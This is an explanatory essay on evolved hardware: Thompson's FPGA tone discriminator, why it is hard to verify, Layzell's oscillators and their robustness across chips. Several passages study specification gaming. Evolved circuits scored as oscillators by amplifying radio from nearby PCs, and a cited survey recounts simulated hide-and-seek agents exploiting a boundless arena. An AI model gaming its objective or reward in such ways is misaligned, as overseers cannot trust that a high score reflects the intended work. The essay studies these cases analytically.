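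He then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. At 43.0 °C the previously steady output for the fast tone dropped to 0 volts for a small part of the time. At 23.5 °C the problem was instead with the slow tone, for which the output sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

These small errors came from large shifts in the circuit's frequency limits. At 43.0 °C even 10.4 kilohertz was too slow to give a steady 5 volts, so warming the chip by about 12 degrees had more than doubled the upper limit of 4.5 kilohertz. At 23.5 °C a tone of 1.04 kilohertz was too fast for a steady 0 volts, so cooling the chip by about 8 degrees had reduced the lower limit by more than a third. The limits moved because the circuit had only its own components to measure time with, and their electrical properties change with temperature. The circuit still worked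 over a useful temperature range because one tone had ten times the frequency of the other, and the range would have been narrower if the tones had been closer together.

The case temperature had varied by about 5 degrees in either direction during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson wrote that nobody could reasonably expect more of it. As a product, though, it compares badly with conventional circuits. According to Davidson, microprocessors of the time typically worked from −20 to 80 °C, a range ten times as wide. He added that the evolved circuit would no longer be cheap and low-power if it needed a temperature controller.

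### Moving the circuit

Delays and capacitances vary within a chip as well as between chips. To test how much the circuit depended on the region where it evolved, Thompson loaded all 50 members of the final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip.

When Thompson moved the population to a new region of the chip, the score of the string that had been best in the old region fell by about 7%, but another string came within 0.1% of a perfect score. He let evolution continue there, and after 100 generations, which take about seven hours at 5 seconds per test, the best circuit was perfect again. When he moved the new population back to the original region, the best string again lost some of its score, and a different one worked perfectly.

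Davidson's description of the moved circuit as "unreliable" is compatible with a loss of 7%. The score measures the difference between two average voltages, so a 7% loss could mean, for example, that the output was at the wrong voltage 3.5% of the time during each tone. The average would still identify the tone clearly, but any digital circuit connected to the output would read each lapse as a wrong bit.

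The recovery also depended on keeping the whole population of 50 strings. A manufacturer who had kept only the best one would have had an unreliable circuit in the new region. Testing all 50 would have found a nearly perfect one in about four minutes, but the manufacturer would have to repeat this test for every new piece of silicon.

In the 1996 paper, Thompson asked whether the circuit would work on other chips but tested it only in other regions of the same chip. In a later test on a second, nominally identical chip, the circuit's performance also deteriorated. He had already planned to try to address this by scoring each candidate circuit on about ten chips.

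Thompson's measurements show that the circuit lost a small part of its score in a new place and that evolution could quickly repair the loss. Even a small loss is disqualifying for an engineer who needs identical copies, but it is much easier to fix than total failure. In a popular version of the story, the circuit worked on one chip and failed completely on every other. Damn Interesting's article says only that the final program "did not work reliably" on other chips of the same type, but a reader commenting below it was already discussing a design that works on only one specimen. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* is closer to the evidence and describes varying amounts of degradation.

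### How large the gain was

Thompson claimed that the circuit used "significantly less silicon area" than a human designer would need for the same problem, but added that such claims "are always open to attack from genius designers". He did not build a conventional circuit under the same limits, and neither the paper nor the later accounts describe one. Davidson nevertheless reported that the circuit had fewer than a tenth of the components a human would have used, which would put the human version at more than 320 cells. The forum user rkagerer went further and called the evolved circuit more compact than anything a human engineer would ever come up with.

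A rough calculation suggests that the gap may be smaller. A designer could break the ban on feedback once, to build a clock, and follow the digital rules everywhere else. The simplest clock is a ring oscillator, a loop of cells with an odd number of inversions, in which a signal keeps circulating and flips on each pass. Davidson reports Thompson's view that this would need far more than 100 cells. That is true of a ring that is slow enough by itself, since at 5 nanoseconds per cell, a period of 0.1 milliseconds would require 10,000 cells.

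However, the designer could build a small, fast ring and slow its output down. A ring of about 20 cells has a period of roughly 200 nanoseconds. Ten flip-flops in a row, each halving the frequency, would lengthen this to about 0.2 milliseconds, between the periods of the two tones. Every cell of the XC6216 contains a flip-flop, although Thompson did not let evolution use them. The designer would need more cells to compare this signal with the input and to hold the answer, so the finished circuit might still be larger than the evolved circuit's 32 cells. But it could plausibly fit in the same 100-cell corner, and the designer would have to build it to find out how much smaller the evolved circuit is.

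The ban on clocks also makes the gain look more useful than it is. Nearly every digital system already has a clock, so an engineer would rarely have to do without one. Thompson did not repeat the run with a clock available, as he and his colleagues had done with the robot, so the experiment does not show whether the clock would have gone unused or led to an even smaller circuit.

The experiment gives much stronger support to the claim that evolution can find working circuits outside the digital rules. A circuit of 100 cells that followed those rules and had no clock could produce almost no difference in output between the tones, but evolution without the rules reached a clean separation in about 4,100 generations. It had no model of the chip and used physical effects that Thompson could not identify. Davidson reports that it was then fairly easy to continue the process until the chip could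 distinguish the spoken words "go" and "stop".

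## What could be verified about a circuit nobody fully understood

The tone discriminator worked whenever Thompson tested it under the conditions in which it had evolved, but each test during the search lasted only five seconds. An engineer using it needs to know whether it will still work after months or years. Heat and ageing could make it fail, and so could its own feedback, because even simple systems sometimes behave regularly for a long time and then change abruptly without an outside cause. If a circuit did this once a week, five-second tests would almost never reveal it.

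In 1999 Thompson and Layzell published an analysis of how the circuit worked. They argued that even a partial explanation is useful to an engineer if it rules out some ways the circuit's behaviour could change over time. Watching the circuit's input and output in normal use would have taught them little, because selection had already made the circuit respond to those inputs as the task required. So they measured signals inside the chip, applied unusual inputs, built a copy from other components and examined the circuit's ancestors.

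### A timer with no visible activity

They began by assuming that every cell behaved as an ordinary logic gate, which let them draw the circuit as a logic diagram. The assumption was doubtful, because the diagram contained several feedback loops and no clock. But it helped that in many of the gates, a single input could fix the output regardless of the others. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 0 whenever any of its inputs is 0.

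Thompson and Layzell divided the diagram into parts A, B and C. When the circuit's input rose to 1, a cascade of gates broke every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, every gate in those two parts had settled at 0 or 1, and it stayed there until the input fell.

Part C contains a multiplexer whose output feeds back to one of its own inputs through an even number of inversions, with a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. While B is static, the multiplexer selects this loop, which can then hold a bit, much as two inverters in a ring do. The circuit's output comes from this loop, so the circuit keeps giving its previous answer while the input is high.

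Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit responded correctly even to single pulses, although nothing during evolution had required this. Each pulse of the 1-kilohertz tone lasts 500 microseconds, and each pulse of the 10-kilohertz tone lasts 50. One short pulse switched the output from 0 to 1, and further short pulses left it there. One long pulse switched it back to 0. The output changed only after the input fell at the end of a pulse, and it settled within 200 nanoseconds, sometimes after a brief oscillation. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference, even when they were as short as 200 nanoseconds.

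These findings are hard to reconcile because the gates were static for more than 99.9% of even the short pulse, yet the output immediately afterwards depended on how long the pulse had lasted. Something in the chip had measured a time thousands of times longer than a gate delay while no gate was switching.

Thompson and Layzell therefore looked for activity that the logic diagram might have missed. A chip of this type draws extra current when its internal voltages change, but the current fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also connected internal signals, one at a time, to an outside pin. This sometimes altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit could still tell the pulses apart. None of these signals changed during a pulse.

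Very short pulses, or glitches, might still have been circulating too fast to be seen at an external pin. To find them, Thompson and Layzell built a detector from two of the chip's cells. Any glitch strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds should have triggered it, but it recorded none in any loop.

### What they ruled out and what they could explain

The lack of activity ruled out circulating glitches and the beating that the earlier simulated oscillator had relied on. Thompson and Layzell also ruled out metastability and the possibility that the chip timed the pulse by slowly heating itself.

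They next tried to reproduce the behaviour outside the FPGA. In a digital simulation they tried many delays and parasitic capacitances, but the simulated circuit never distinguished the tones. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, imitating how the FPGA forms its gates and the relative delays between them. This copy didn't work either, and it too showed no activity during a pulse. The failures suggest that the timing depended on some property of the FPGA that the logic diagram leaves out. These failures are weaker evidence than the direct measurements, because the delays in the diagram were only rough estimates from the manufacturer's maximum values.

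Thompson and Layzell found a better clue in the circuit's ancestors. They went back through the run to the first circuit that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations between them had only made changes such as choosing a different source for an input that a cell's function ignored. The step that first made the circuit sensitive to frequency therefore changed nothing in the digital model.

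The final circuit still used this effect in part A. When the input fell, A began to oscillate, and for the first 100 nanoseconds the oscillation depended on the length of the pulse that had just ended. Parts B and C turned this difference in oscillation into a steady 0 or 1. Thompson and Layzell understood this process well enough to simulate it, and found that the delays on the connections from A to B and C were crucial.

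This also explained the influence of the grey cells, which all lay on or next to these connections and apparently fine-tuned their delays. When Thompson and Layzell changed the corresponding delays in the simulation, the effect resembled that of interfering with the grey cells on the chip.

Thompson and Layzell did not establish how the pulse length determined the way A started to oscillate. They guessed that an unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they were not sure. The earlier temperature measurements fit this guess. The current that leaks through a switched-off silicon transistor roughly doubles with every 10 degrees of warming, while gate delays change much less. Warming the chip by about 12 degrees had more than doubled one of the circuit's frequency limits, roughly as expected if a capacitance was draining through leakage. This evidence is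 only circumstantial, since other slow electrical effects might vary similarly with temperature.

More than two decades later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated the experiment on a modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, and again produced a tone discriminator. The new set-up could load over 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier approaches, which makes it easier to evolve many circuits and compare them. But studying circuits on a different chip can't establish how the original circuit measured time.

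### Whether the circuit would keep working

Thompson and Layzell could not explain the timer, but they concluded that long-term misbehaviour was "highly unlikely" because the circuit resets so often. Every time the input goes high, which happens a thousand or more times a second, the gates return to a stable state that the logic diagram predicts. Any irregular behaviour in the loops therefore has only the low half of a cycle to develop, which is 500 microseconds for the slow tone, so the circuit has little opportunity to drift slowly into a strange state.

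The reset also makes the short tests more informative. Each five-second test contained about 27,500 pulses, and the circuit started from nearly the same state after each pulse. A fault that could develop within half a cycle had thousands of chances to appear in every test.

One bit survives the reset because part C keeps the previous answer. This should do little harm, since the circuit determines its answer again after the next pulse. The argument has more serious gaps.

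According to Thompson and Layzell, the length of the pulse leaves a trace in something other than the logic state, and the reset acts only on the logic. The correct responses to pulses 200 nanoseconds apart suggest that the trace of one pulse does not disturb the next, but they are not evidence about changes over months. If the timer is a leaky capacitance, its rate could shift as the chip ages, and nobody can calculate by how much without knowing which part of the chip it is.

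The argument also depends on a tone being present. If the input stays at 0, the reset never happens and part A can keep oscillating. Thompson left no gaps between the test tones and reset the chip before each test, so the search never scored a circuit on its behaviour after a long silence. Part C normally holds the output steady while the other parts oscillate, but the reset does not guarantee that this will continue indefinitely.

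Without explaining the timer, Thompson and Layzell could therefore establish that while a tone is present, the circuit's own logic is unlikely to cause a sudden failure after a long period of normal work. This is a gain over testing alone, but it does not let anyone predict the error rate on a ten-year-old chip.

### How much testing can prove

For a use in which lives depend on the circuit, an engineer would want a number. Suppose that someone treats the circuit as a black box, runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of this perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

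(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The true failure rate may be much lower than 3/n, but the test can't show that. If the circuit had given the correct output after all 27,500 pulses of a five-second test, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 1 error in 9,000 pulses, or about one error every second at 10,000 pulses a second.

The same formula works for continuous running, with hours in place of trials. A week (168 hours) without failure shows only that the circuit fails less often than about once in 56 hours. Showing a rate below one failure in 10⁹ hours would take 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

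That target comes from aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil transport aircraft. This is less extreme than it looks, because over 30 years it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

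Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the test time for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for one failure is about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, and still 114 years with 10,000. They noted that cost rarely allows testing more than 10 units.

A different statistical method leads to much the same result. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

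t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give even odds that the system will survive another period as long as the test. Even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours require 10⁹ hours of testing. The only way to shorten the test is to start with a strong and justified belief that the system is reliable.

These limits apply to any black box, and both papers are mainly about software that people wrote. But testers of ordinary software can save time in ways that testers of the evolved circuit cannot. Ten thousand copies of a program are identical, so testers can add their test hours together. The evolved configuration performed worse on a second chip, so a perfect record on one chip is weak evidence about another. Software testers can also run a program faster than in real use. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computers had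 made very extensive simulated testing feasible, although testers must then be able to trust the test equipment. Nobody knows how to speed up the discriminator's physical timer, and Thompson and Layzell's simulations did not reproduce its behaviour.

Repairing failures as they appear does not solve the problem. In the data that Butler and Finelli examined, removing six bugs reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each repair can also introduce a new fault. Repairing an evolved circuit would probably mean evolving it further, which would produce a different circuit with no test record.

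Another idea is to run three circuits and take a majority vote. If each fails on one execution in a million, independently of the others, two fail together about 3 times in 10¹² executions. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without the same impossibly long test. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three evolved discriminators on one circuit board would share a more obvious weakness, because a hot day could shift the timing of all three.

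That leaves the prior belief, which, according to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers justify with well-understood theory, experience of similar products, simple designs and generous safety margins. A record of success with the same design method is weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that the next one will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes, the chance that the next product will not be reliable enough is 1 in 12. The unconstrained method had no record of producing even one product this reliable.

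At least for heat, the evolved circuit is easier to monitor than a conventional digital circuit. The discriminator's output starts to flicker slightly as the chip becomes too hot or too cold, so a tester can measure how much margin is left. Digital circuits usually work normally until they approach their thermal limits and then fail abruptly. The evolved circuit also has this advantage over software, which can fail on a particular combination of inputs without warning, so engineers can't stress a program heavily and infer that it is safe under normal conditions.

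None of this sets a single numerical limit for all systems. Littlewood and Strigini complained that others had credited them with fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. They had argued only that the limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it. The evidence for the tone discriminator was a partial explanation and some short tests on one chip, which is far too little for use in an aircraft.

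### A simple mechanism around the unexplained part

Thompson and Layzell proposed a way to use such circuits in critical applications without fully explaining them. Engineers would surround the circuit with a much simpler error-recovery mechanism, and perhaps formally verify that mechanism. When it detects a failure, it could reset the circuit to a safe starting state. The better the engineers understand how the circuit can fail, the easier the mechanism is to build.

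Safety engineers already do something similar with ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting safety-critical functions into simple subsystems that are as separate as possible from the rest. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need a lower risk have to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

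A rough calculation shows why this can succeed where a vote among similar circuits may not. Let p be the probability that the evolved circuit fails on a demand, and q the probability that the mechanism contains any design fault at all. A fault-free mechanism catches every dangerous failure, so if the two probabilities are independent,

probability of an uncaught failure ≤ p × q

Suppose 30,000 demands without a failure have limited p to about 10⁻⁴, and careful verification justifies a q of 10⁻³. Their product is 10⁻⁷, the level that Littlewood and Strigini give for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Supporting the same figure by testing alone would take 30 million demands without a failure.

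The independence assumption is also easier to defend here than in a vote. Two similar circuits may both fail on the same difficult input, whereas the mechanism either has a design fault or doesn't from the time it is built, regardless of the input. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that good engineering practice is better evidence that a system has no faults than that it has a particular low failure rate.

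The calculation is only as accurate as q, which is judged rather than measured. If the designers misunderstood which failures are dangerous, that mistake could affect both the tests of the circuit and the verification of the mechanism. Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong. Because q covers only the mechanism's design, its physical breakdowns need a separate allowance. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that an accurate reliability analysis is practical only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. That favours a very small mechanism with few connections to the circuit it guards.

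Resetting the tone discriminator would not correct every failure. It could stop an irregular oscillation, but the input already resets the logic during every cycle. It would not restore a frequency limit that had shifted because the chip was hot or old, so the circuit would repeat the error after restarting. For such failures the mechanism needs a fallback, such as a conventional circuit or a safe shutdown.

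The mechanism also has to recognise the failure. To catch every wrong answer from the discriminator, it would have to identify the tone itself. That is easy with a clock, but then there is no reason to keep the evolved circuit. Adding such a mechanism makes sense only where checking is much simpler than the task, or where only a few failures are dangerous. For example, the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor only has to detect that conditions have become potentially unsafe, not work out how to run the reactor.

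## The oscillator circuit that picked up radio waves

One reason Thompson and Layzell could not find the tone discriminator's timer is that test equipment cannot reach most of the inside of an FPGA. Layzell had by then built the evolvable motherboard, which largely avoids this problem because a program connects ordinary electronic components on it through switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell used the board to evolve oscillators. Half of the runs succeeded, but some high-scoring circuits were radio receivers that amplified signals from computers in the same room instead of generating their own.

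### The evolvable motherboard

The board has a 48-by-48 grid of wires and about 1,500 analogue switches that can join them. Experimenters plug in the components they want to study, such as transistors or amplifiers. The evolving string of bits determines which switches are closed, and a computer can set all the switches in less than a millisecond. Experimenters can then measure the voltage on any wire.

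Random switch settings can easily short-circuit the power supply. Layzell arranged the supply so that any short circuit passes through at least two switches, each with a resistance of more than 50 ohms. At 2.5 volts, the current then stays below 25 milliamps, which is about as much as a switch can carry. The program can therefore load any string without checking it, as on the XC6216.

The switches are also the hardest part of the board to analyze. Each one is a semiconductor device inside a chip, with a little capacitance and inductance of its own. Engineers can probe its two ends but not the circuitry between them. Layzell warned from the start that evolved circuits might use this capacitance and inductance.

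### A score that rewarded noise

Layzell wanted a circuit of ten bipolar transistors to oscillate at precisely 25 kilohertz without the capacitors that conventional oscillators use for timing. This is harder than making logic gates oscillate, because a network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages and currents are set precisely, which random connections almost never achieve.

Layzell's first attempts rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation. Almost no random circuits oscillated, so there was nothing to select. He then rewarded the strength of any output signal, even noise. Thompson had scored average voltages for a similar reason.

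A converter between the board and the computer turned the output's frequency into a voltage, with 3 volts for 25 kilohertz. It responded only to signals stronger than 10 millivolts. After loading a circuit, the program waited 5 milliseconds and then took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart. The score was

fitness = a + k × (lowest f / highest f) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

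where a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, the lowest and highest f come from the 20 readings, and k is the converter's constant, 3 volts per 25 kilohertz.

A perfectly steady signal scores 3 points on the frequency term at 25 kilohertz and 1.5 points at 12.5 or 37.5 kilohertz. If the readings vary between 20 and 30 kilohertz and average 25, the ratio of the lowest reading to the highest reduces the score from 3 to 2.

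Layzell used the 60-hertz limit to keep the converter from mistaking the 50-hertz hum of British mains wiring for an oscillation. He had therefore foreseen that a circuit might score by picking up a signal from the room, but he excluded only the signal he knew about.

### Receivers that scored as oscillators

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the 25 kilohertz target and outputs of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, nobody had previously reached a target frequency by evolving oscillators on physical hardware.

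Other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. Their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs.

A receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, because a small aerial can supply very little. The copper tracks on the motherboard acted as the aerial. They led to an open programmable switch with a resistance of at least 100 megohms. Enough of the signal got through the switch for the transistors to amplify, although a designer would treat it as a break in the circuit.

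The circuits' response to nearby people supports this account of the input. When somebody brought a hand close to a circuit, its output voltage rose and stayed high, but the voltage fell if the person was earthed. Only a circuit with an extremely high input resistance responds this way. However, the test does not identify the source of the signals, and the paper describes no trial in which anyone switched the PCs off. Bird and Layzell wrote only that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals.

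Bird and Layzell attributed the radios to the reward for amplitude, but the formula suggests that this was only part of the cause. If amplitude was measured in volts, a 50-millivolt signal earned 0.05 points for amplitude and could earn up to 3 for frequency. Most of a radio's high score must then have come from the frequency term. The amplitude reward probably mattered earlier, when it favoured circuits that amplified any signal that reached them. Once such a circuit's output passed 10 millivolts, the converter registered its frequency, and a signal from a PC could earn the remaining points.

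A signal whose frequency changes many times a second could pass as steady because the measurement was so short. Twenty readings at intervals of 100 microseconds cover 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at 25 kilohertz. The program tested many similar circuits, so it probably measured some of them while their signals happened to be steady. The tone discriminator's test lasted 2,500 times as long.

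Several circuits picked up a computer's hum, and the oscilloscope exposed them, but Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) described a single circuit that "cheated" by passing the hum to the oscilloscope. Layzell told the magazine that he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor", as one does when a child solves a common problem in an original way. Bird called the radio an "intuition pump", a vivid example that helps people think about a problem, and people later used it that way in arguments about AI.

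### What else the circuits needed

In an earlier experiment on the same motherboard, Layzell had evolved a NOT gate that also depended on its surroundings. A NOT gate outputs 1 for an input of 0 and 0 for an input of 1. This one worked almost perfectly but had no connection to the 0-volt side of its power supply, so in theory it shouldn't have worked. Its current was flowing to ground through the oscilloscope he was using to watch it, and when he unplugged it, the gate stopped working. In a simulation with a 10-megohm resistor in place of the oscilloscope, the gate worked again.

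Some of the real oscillators failed when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. After Layzell reloaded the configuration, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off. It failed only if he set the switches in a different order from the original. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced. Unplugging the iron probably sent a small disturbance through the supply that stopped the oscillation, and the circuit could not restart by itself.

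The oscillators also depended on their particular transistors. When Layzell replaced these with others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, which could turn 25 kilohertz into 17.5 or 32.5. The NOT gate scored almost the same with new transistors, although it relied on the oscilloscope. A circuit that passes a test for dependence on particular components may therefore still fail a test for dependence on outside equipment, or the reverse.

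Similar effects appeared in other laboratories. *Evolution in Materio* describes an oscillator evolved on an FPGA whose frequency changed slightly on a different chip. Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolvable systems, told Salon that researchers sometimes powered their circuits through a faulty wire by mistake. Repairing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

### A wrong score and a narrow test

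These experiments revealed two different faults, which accounts of them often merge. The radios scored well because Layzell's formula rewarded any circuit whose output looked steady for 2 milliseconds, although he wanted a circuit that generated a steady signal. The oscillators that failed with the soldering iron did generate the required signal, so their scores were correct, but they depended on conditions that never changed during the search.

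One way to tell these faults apart is to check whether the circuit works in the unchanged laboratory. A radio does not, since its output is weak and its frequency keeps changing, and a longer measurement is enough to reveal this. The soldering-iron oscillators and the NOT gate would pass a measurement of any length as long as nothing in the room changed. An experimenter has to change something, deliberately or by accident, to discover what they depend on.

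Layzell could have excluded the radios by measuring for longer or by requiring an output of 100 millivolts, which all the successful oscillators reached. Neither change would have affected a circuit that needed its switches set in a particular order, because the program loaded every candidate in the same way. Loading each candidate several times, with the switches set in a different order each time, would have lowered such a circuit's score.

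Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning. They separate systems that exploited a flawed objective from those that pursued a sound objective by exploiting a weakness in their environment, but admit that some cases fit both groups. For example, in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, because the playing area had no edge. The researchers added walls around the area and changed the score to penalise leaving it.

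The radios are a mixed case too, because they depended on both Layzell's formula and a room with PCs. In a room without radio signals, the same formula might have produced only oscillators and weak noise amplifiers, and nobody would have noticed that the formula was wrong.

### Whether the circuit had built a sensor

Bird and Layzell thought the radio was valuable because it had evolved a sense that nobody designed. Researchers who evolve sensors for robots usually work in simulation, where the sensors can respond only to stimuli the programmer has included.

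Natural evolution has no such list, and it often gives old parts new functions. A bone that once supported the gills of fish later propped up their jaws, and in mammals it carries sound through the middle ear. Bird and Layzell argued that a device can develop new sensors this way only if it works in the physical world and its parts have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of stimulus. In the radio, a copper track became an aerial and an open switch became an input.

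*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, a later article by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, compares a device's basic parts to letters. A simulation can combine the programmer's letters into new words, but a physical device can also add letters to the alphabet. Because of an editing error, the article stated that the researchers had connected the circuit-board tracks as an aerial. The journal printed a correction stating that the circuits had done so. The correction matters because the argument depends on nobody having designed the receiver.

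The experiment shows that unconstrained hardware can come to respond to a stimulus that no one chose. It is weaker evidence that the method can produce useful sensors. A robot's sensor has to provide information about the robot's surroundings, but an oscillator needs no such information, and its score did not depend on what the radio signal contained.

An older device is better evidence on this point. In 1958 the cybernetics researcher Gordon Pask ran current through a solution in which threads of iron grew and dissolved, and he supplied more current when the device behaved as he wanted. He deliberately rewarded sensing, which Layzell had done by mistake, and in about half a day he trained the device to distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one.

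Bird and Layzell also claimed that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of new sensors. Taylor, in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, tried to avoid this problem by simulating a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Evolving strings could set cells in only one small area, and only to 0 or 1. To respond to a signal elsewhere in the grid, a string had to start a pattern that would spread under the grid's rules. Taylor therefore did not have to list the possible responses in advance. But the demonstrations were preliminary, and the rules still limited what could influence the outcome. Bird and colleagues acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether computation alone can create new basic parts.

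Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, wrote that few people had followed up the idea in hardware since Pask and Thompson, mainly because real sensors are hard to alter physically. Braccini proposes, but has not tested, giving a robot extra wide-range sensors and software that searches for useful ways to interpret their signals. One suitable sensor detects electric fields from 10 megahertz to 26.5 gigahertz. With this design, engineers would at least know which physical signals could reach the robot, but they would give up some of the freedom that Bird and Layzell wanted, since that sensor could not detect a signal at 25 kilohertz.

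### Transparency at the price of novelty

Bird and Layzell admitted that their circuits "do not always generalise well". They wrote that experimenters could make the circuits more transparent by constraining evolution, but would then lose any advantages of unconventional design, including new sensors. When Bird and colleagues repeated this point a year later, they wrote "more robust" instead of "more transparent". An engineer can explain a transparent circuit and can rely on a robust one when conditions change. A constraint may provide one benefit without the other.

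How much novelty is lost also depends on what the experimenter constrains. Bird and Layzell compared their circuits to organisms that become specialised to stable surroundings, while more general solutions appear only where the surroundings vary. By this reasoning, an experimenter could get more general circuits by varying the laboratory conditions, leaving the transistors as free as before. For an oscillator, this would not sacrifice any useful new sense, because the task requires no outside signal. A metal box around the board would also have kept out most radio signals, whatever their frequency. The choice is harder with a robot, because the experimenter doesn't know in advance which stimuli could be useful and may shield the robot from one it could have learned to detect.

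Layzell could explain the main features of the radios, but not how the real oscillators, the circuits that did what he wanted, kept time. An oscilloscope showed that a typical one, unlike the simulated oscillator, did not use beating. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected failed to oscillate. Bird and Layzell thought the programmable switches were almost certainly involved, but nobody could probe them.

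Lohn told Salon that electrical engineers were dividing into two groups over such designs. Some were content with any circuit that met its specification, while others wanted to know how it worked. Lohn called the second group "the people we can't really help".

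## Evolving circuits that work on other chips

Even an engineer who doesn't mind how a circuit works needs it to work on every chip produced. The tone discriminator scored lower on a second chip, and Layzell's oscillators changed frequency with new transistors. Thompson and his colleagues had proposed varying the chip, temperature and supply voltage during scoring, so that circuits would lose points for depending on a particular chip or operating condition. It was not yet known how much of an evolved circuit's advantage would remain under these tests.

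### Scoring across the operating envelope

Let f(x, e) be the score of a configuration x under conditions e, where e stands for a particular chip, temperature, supply voltage and so on. The tone discriminator's run looked for the x with the highest score under roughly one set of conditions, e₀. To score across an operating envelope, the experimenter chooses several sets of conditions e₁ to eₖ, tests every candidate under all of them, and combines the results in one of two ways:

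average score = (1/k) × Σ f(x, eᵢ)

worst score = the lowest of f(x, e₁), …, f(x, eₖ)

Averaging a circuit's scores across chips can favour one that fails completely on some of them. A circuit that scores 1.0 on four chips and 0 on a fifth averages 0.8, which beats a circuit that scores 0.75 on all five. Ranking the circuits by their worst score would put the second one first. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, credit Horrocks with the first attempt to evolve circuits for many manufacturing variations at once, and he used the average. The robot controller had been scored on the worst of four trials.

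Tolerance has a price on the original chip. Write w(x) for the worst score. If e₀ is among the tested conditions, w(x) can't exceed f(x, e₀), so the best tolerant circuit scores no higher under e₀ than the best circuit for e₀ alone. But the earlier comparison between the set D of circuits that obey the design rules and the larger set U of all configurations holds for w as well:

max w over U ≥ max w over D

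The best tolerant circuit without design rules is therefore at least as good as the best tolerant circuit with them. Some of the gain could survive, but as before, the inequality doesn't guarantee it.

There is also reason to expect some advantage over conventional digital design, which uses noise margins and clock periods to protect every gate, whether or not the task needs that much protection. In 1999 Thompson and colleagues described a strategy for evolving robustness that suits the particular task, circuit and medium. For example, a circuit for a heated office would not be scored lower for failing at −20 °C.

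### Thompson's five chips

*On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) applied the idea to the tone discriminator. According to *On Evolvable Hardware* (Gordon and Bentley), Thompson identified seven properties that affected the circuit's performance: temperature, power supply, manufacturing variations, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and the circuit's position on the FPGA. He then continued evolving the final population from the earlier run on five different FPGAs, which he kept at the limits of the envelope.

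Using several chips at once kept the testing time manageable. If each of the seven properties had only two extremes, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations. At 5 seconds per test, a single candidate would take more than ten minutes, and a run that tested as many candidates as the original would take about five years instead of two weeks. Five chips tested in parallel take hardly more time than one, but they cover only five combinations.

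Testing at the limits assumes that a circuit that works at both ends of a range also works in the middle. This is reasonable for conventional gates, because their delay changes steadily with temperature. The assumption may not hold for a circuit whose mechanism is unknown, although the discriminator's frequency limits did move in a consistent direction across the three temperatures Thompson tested.

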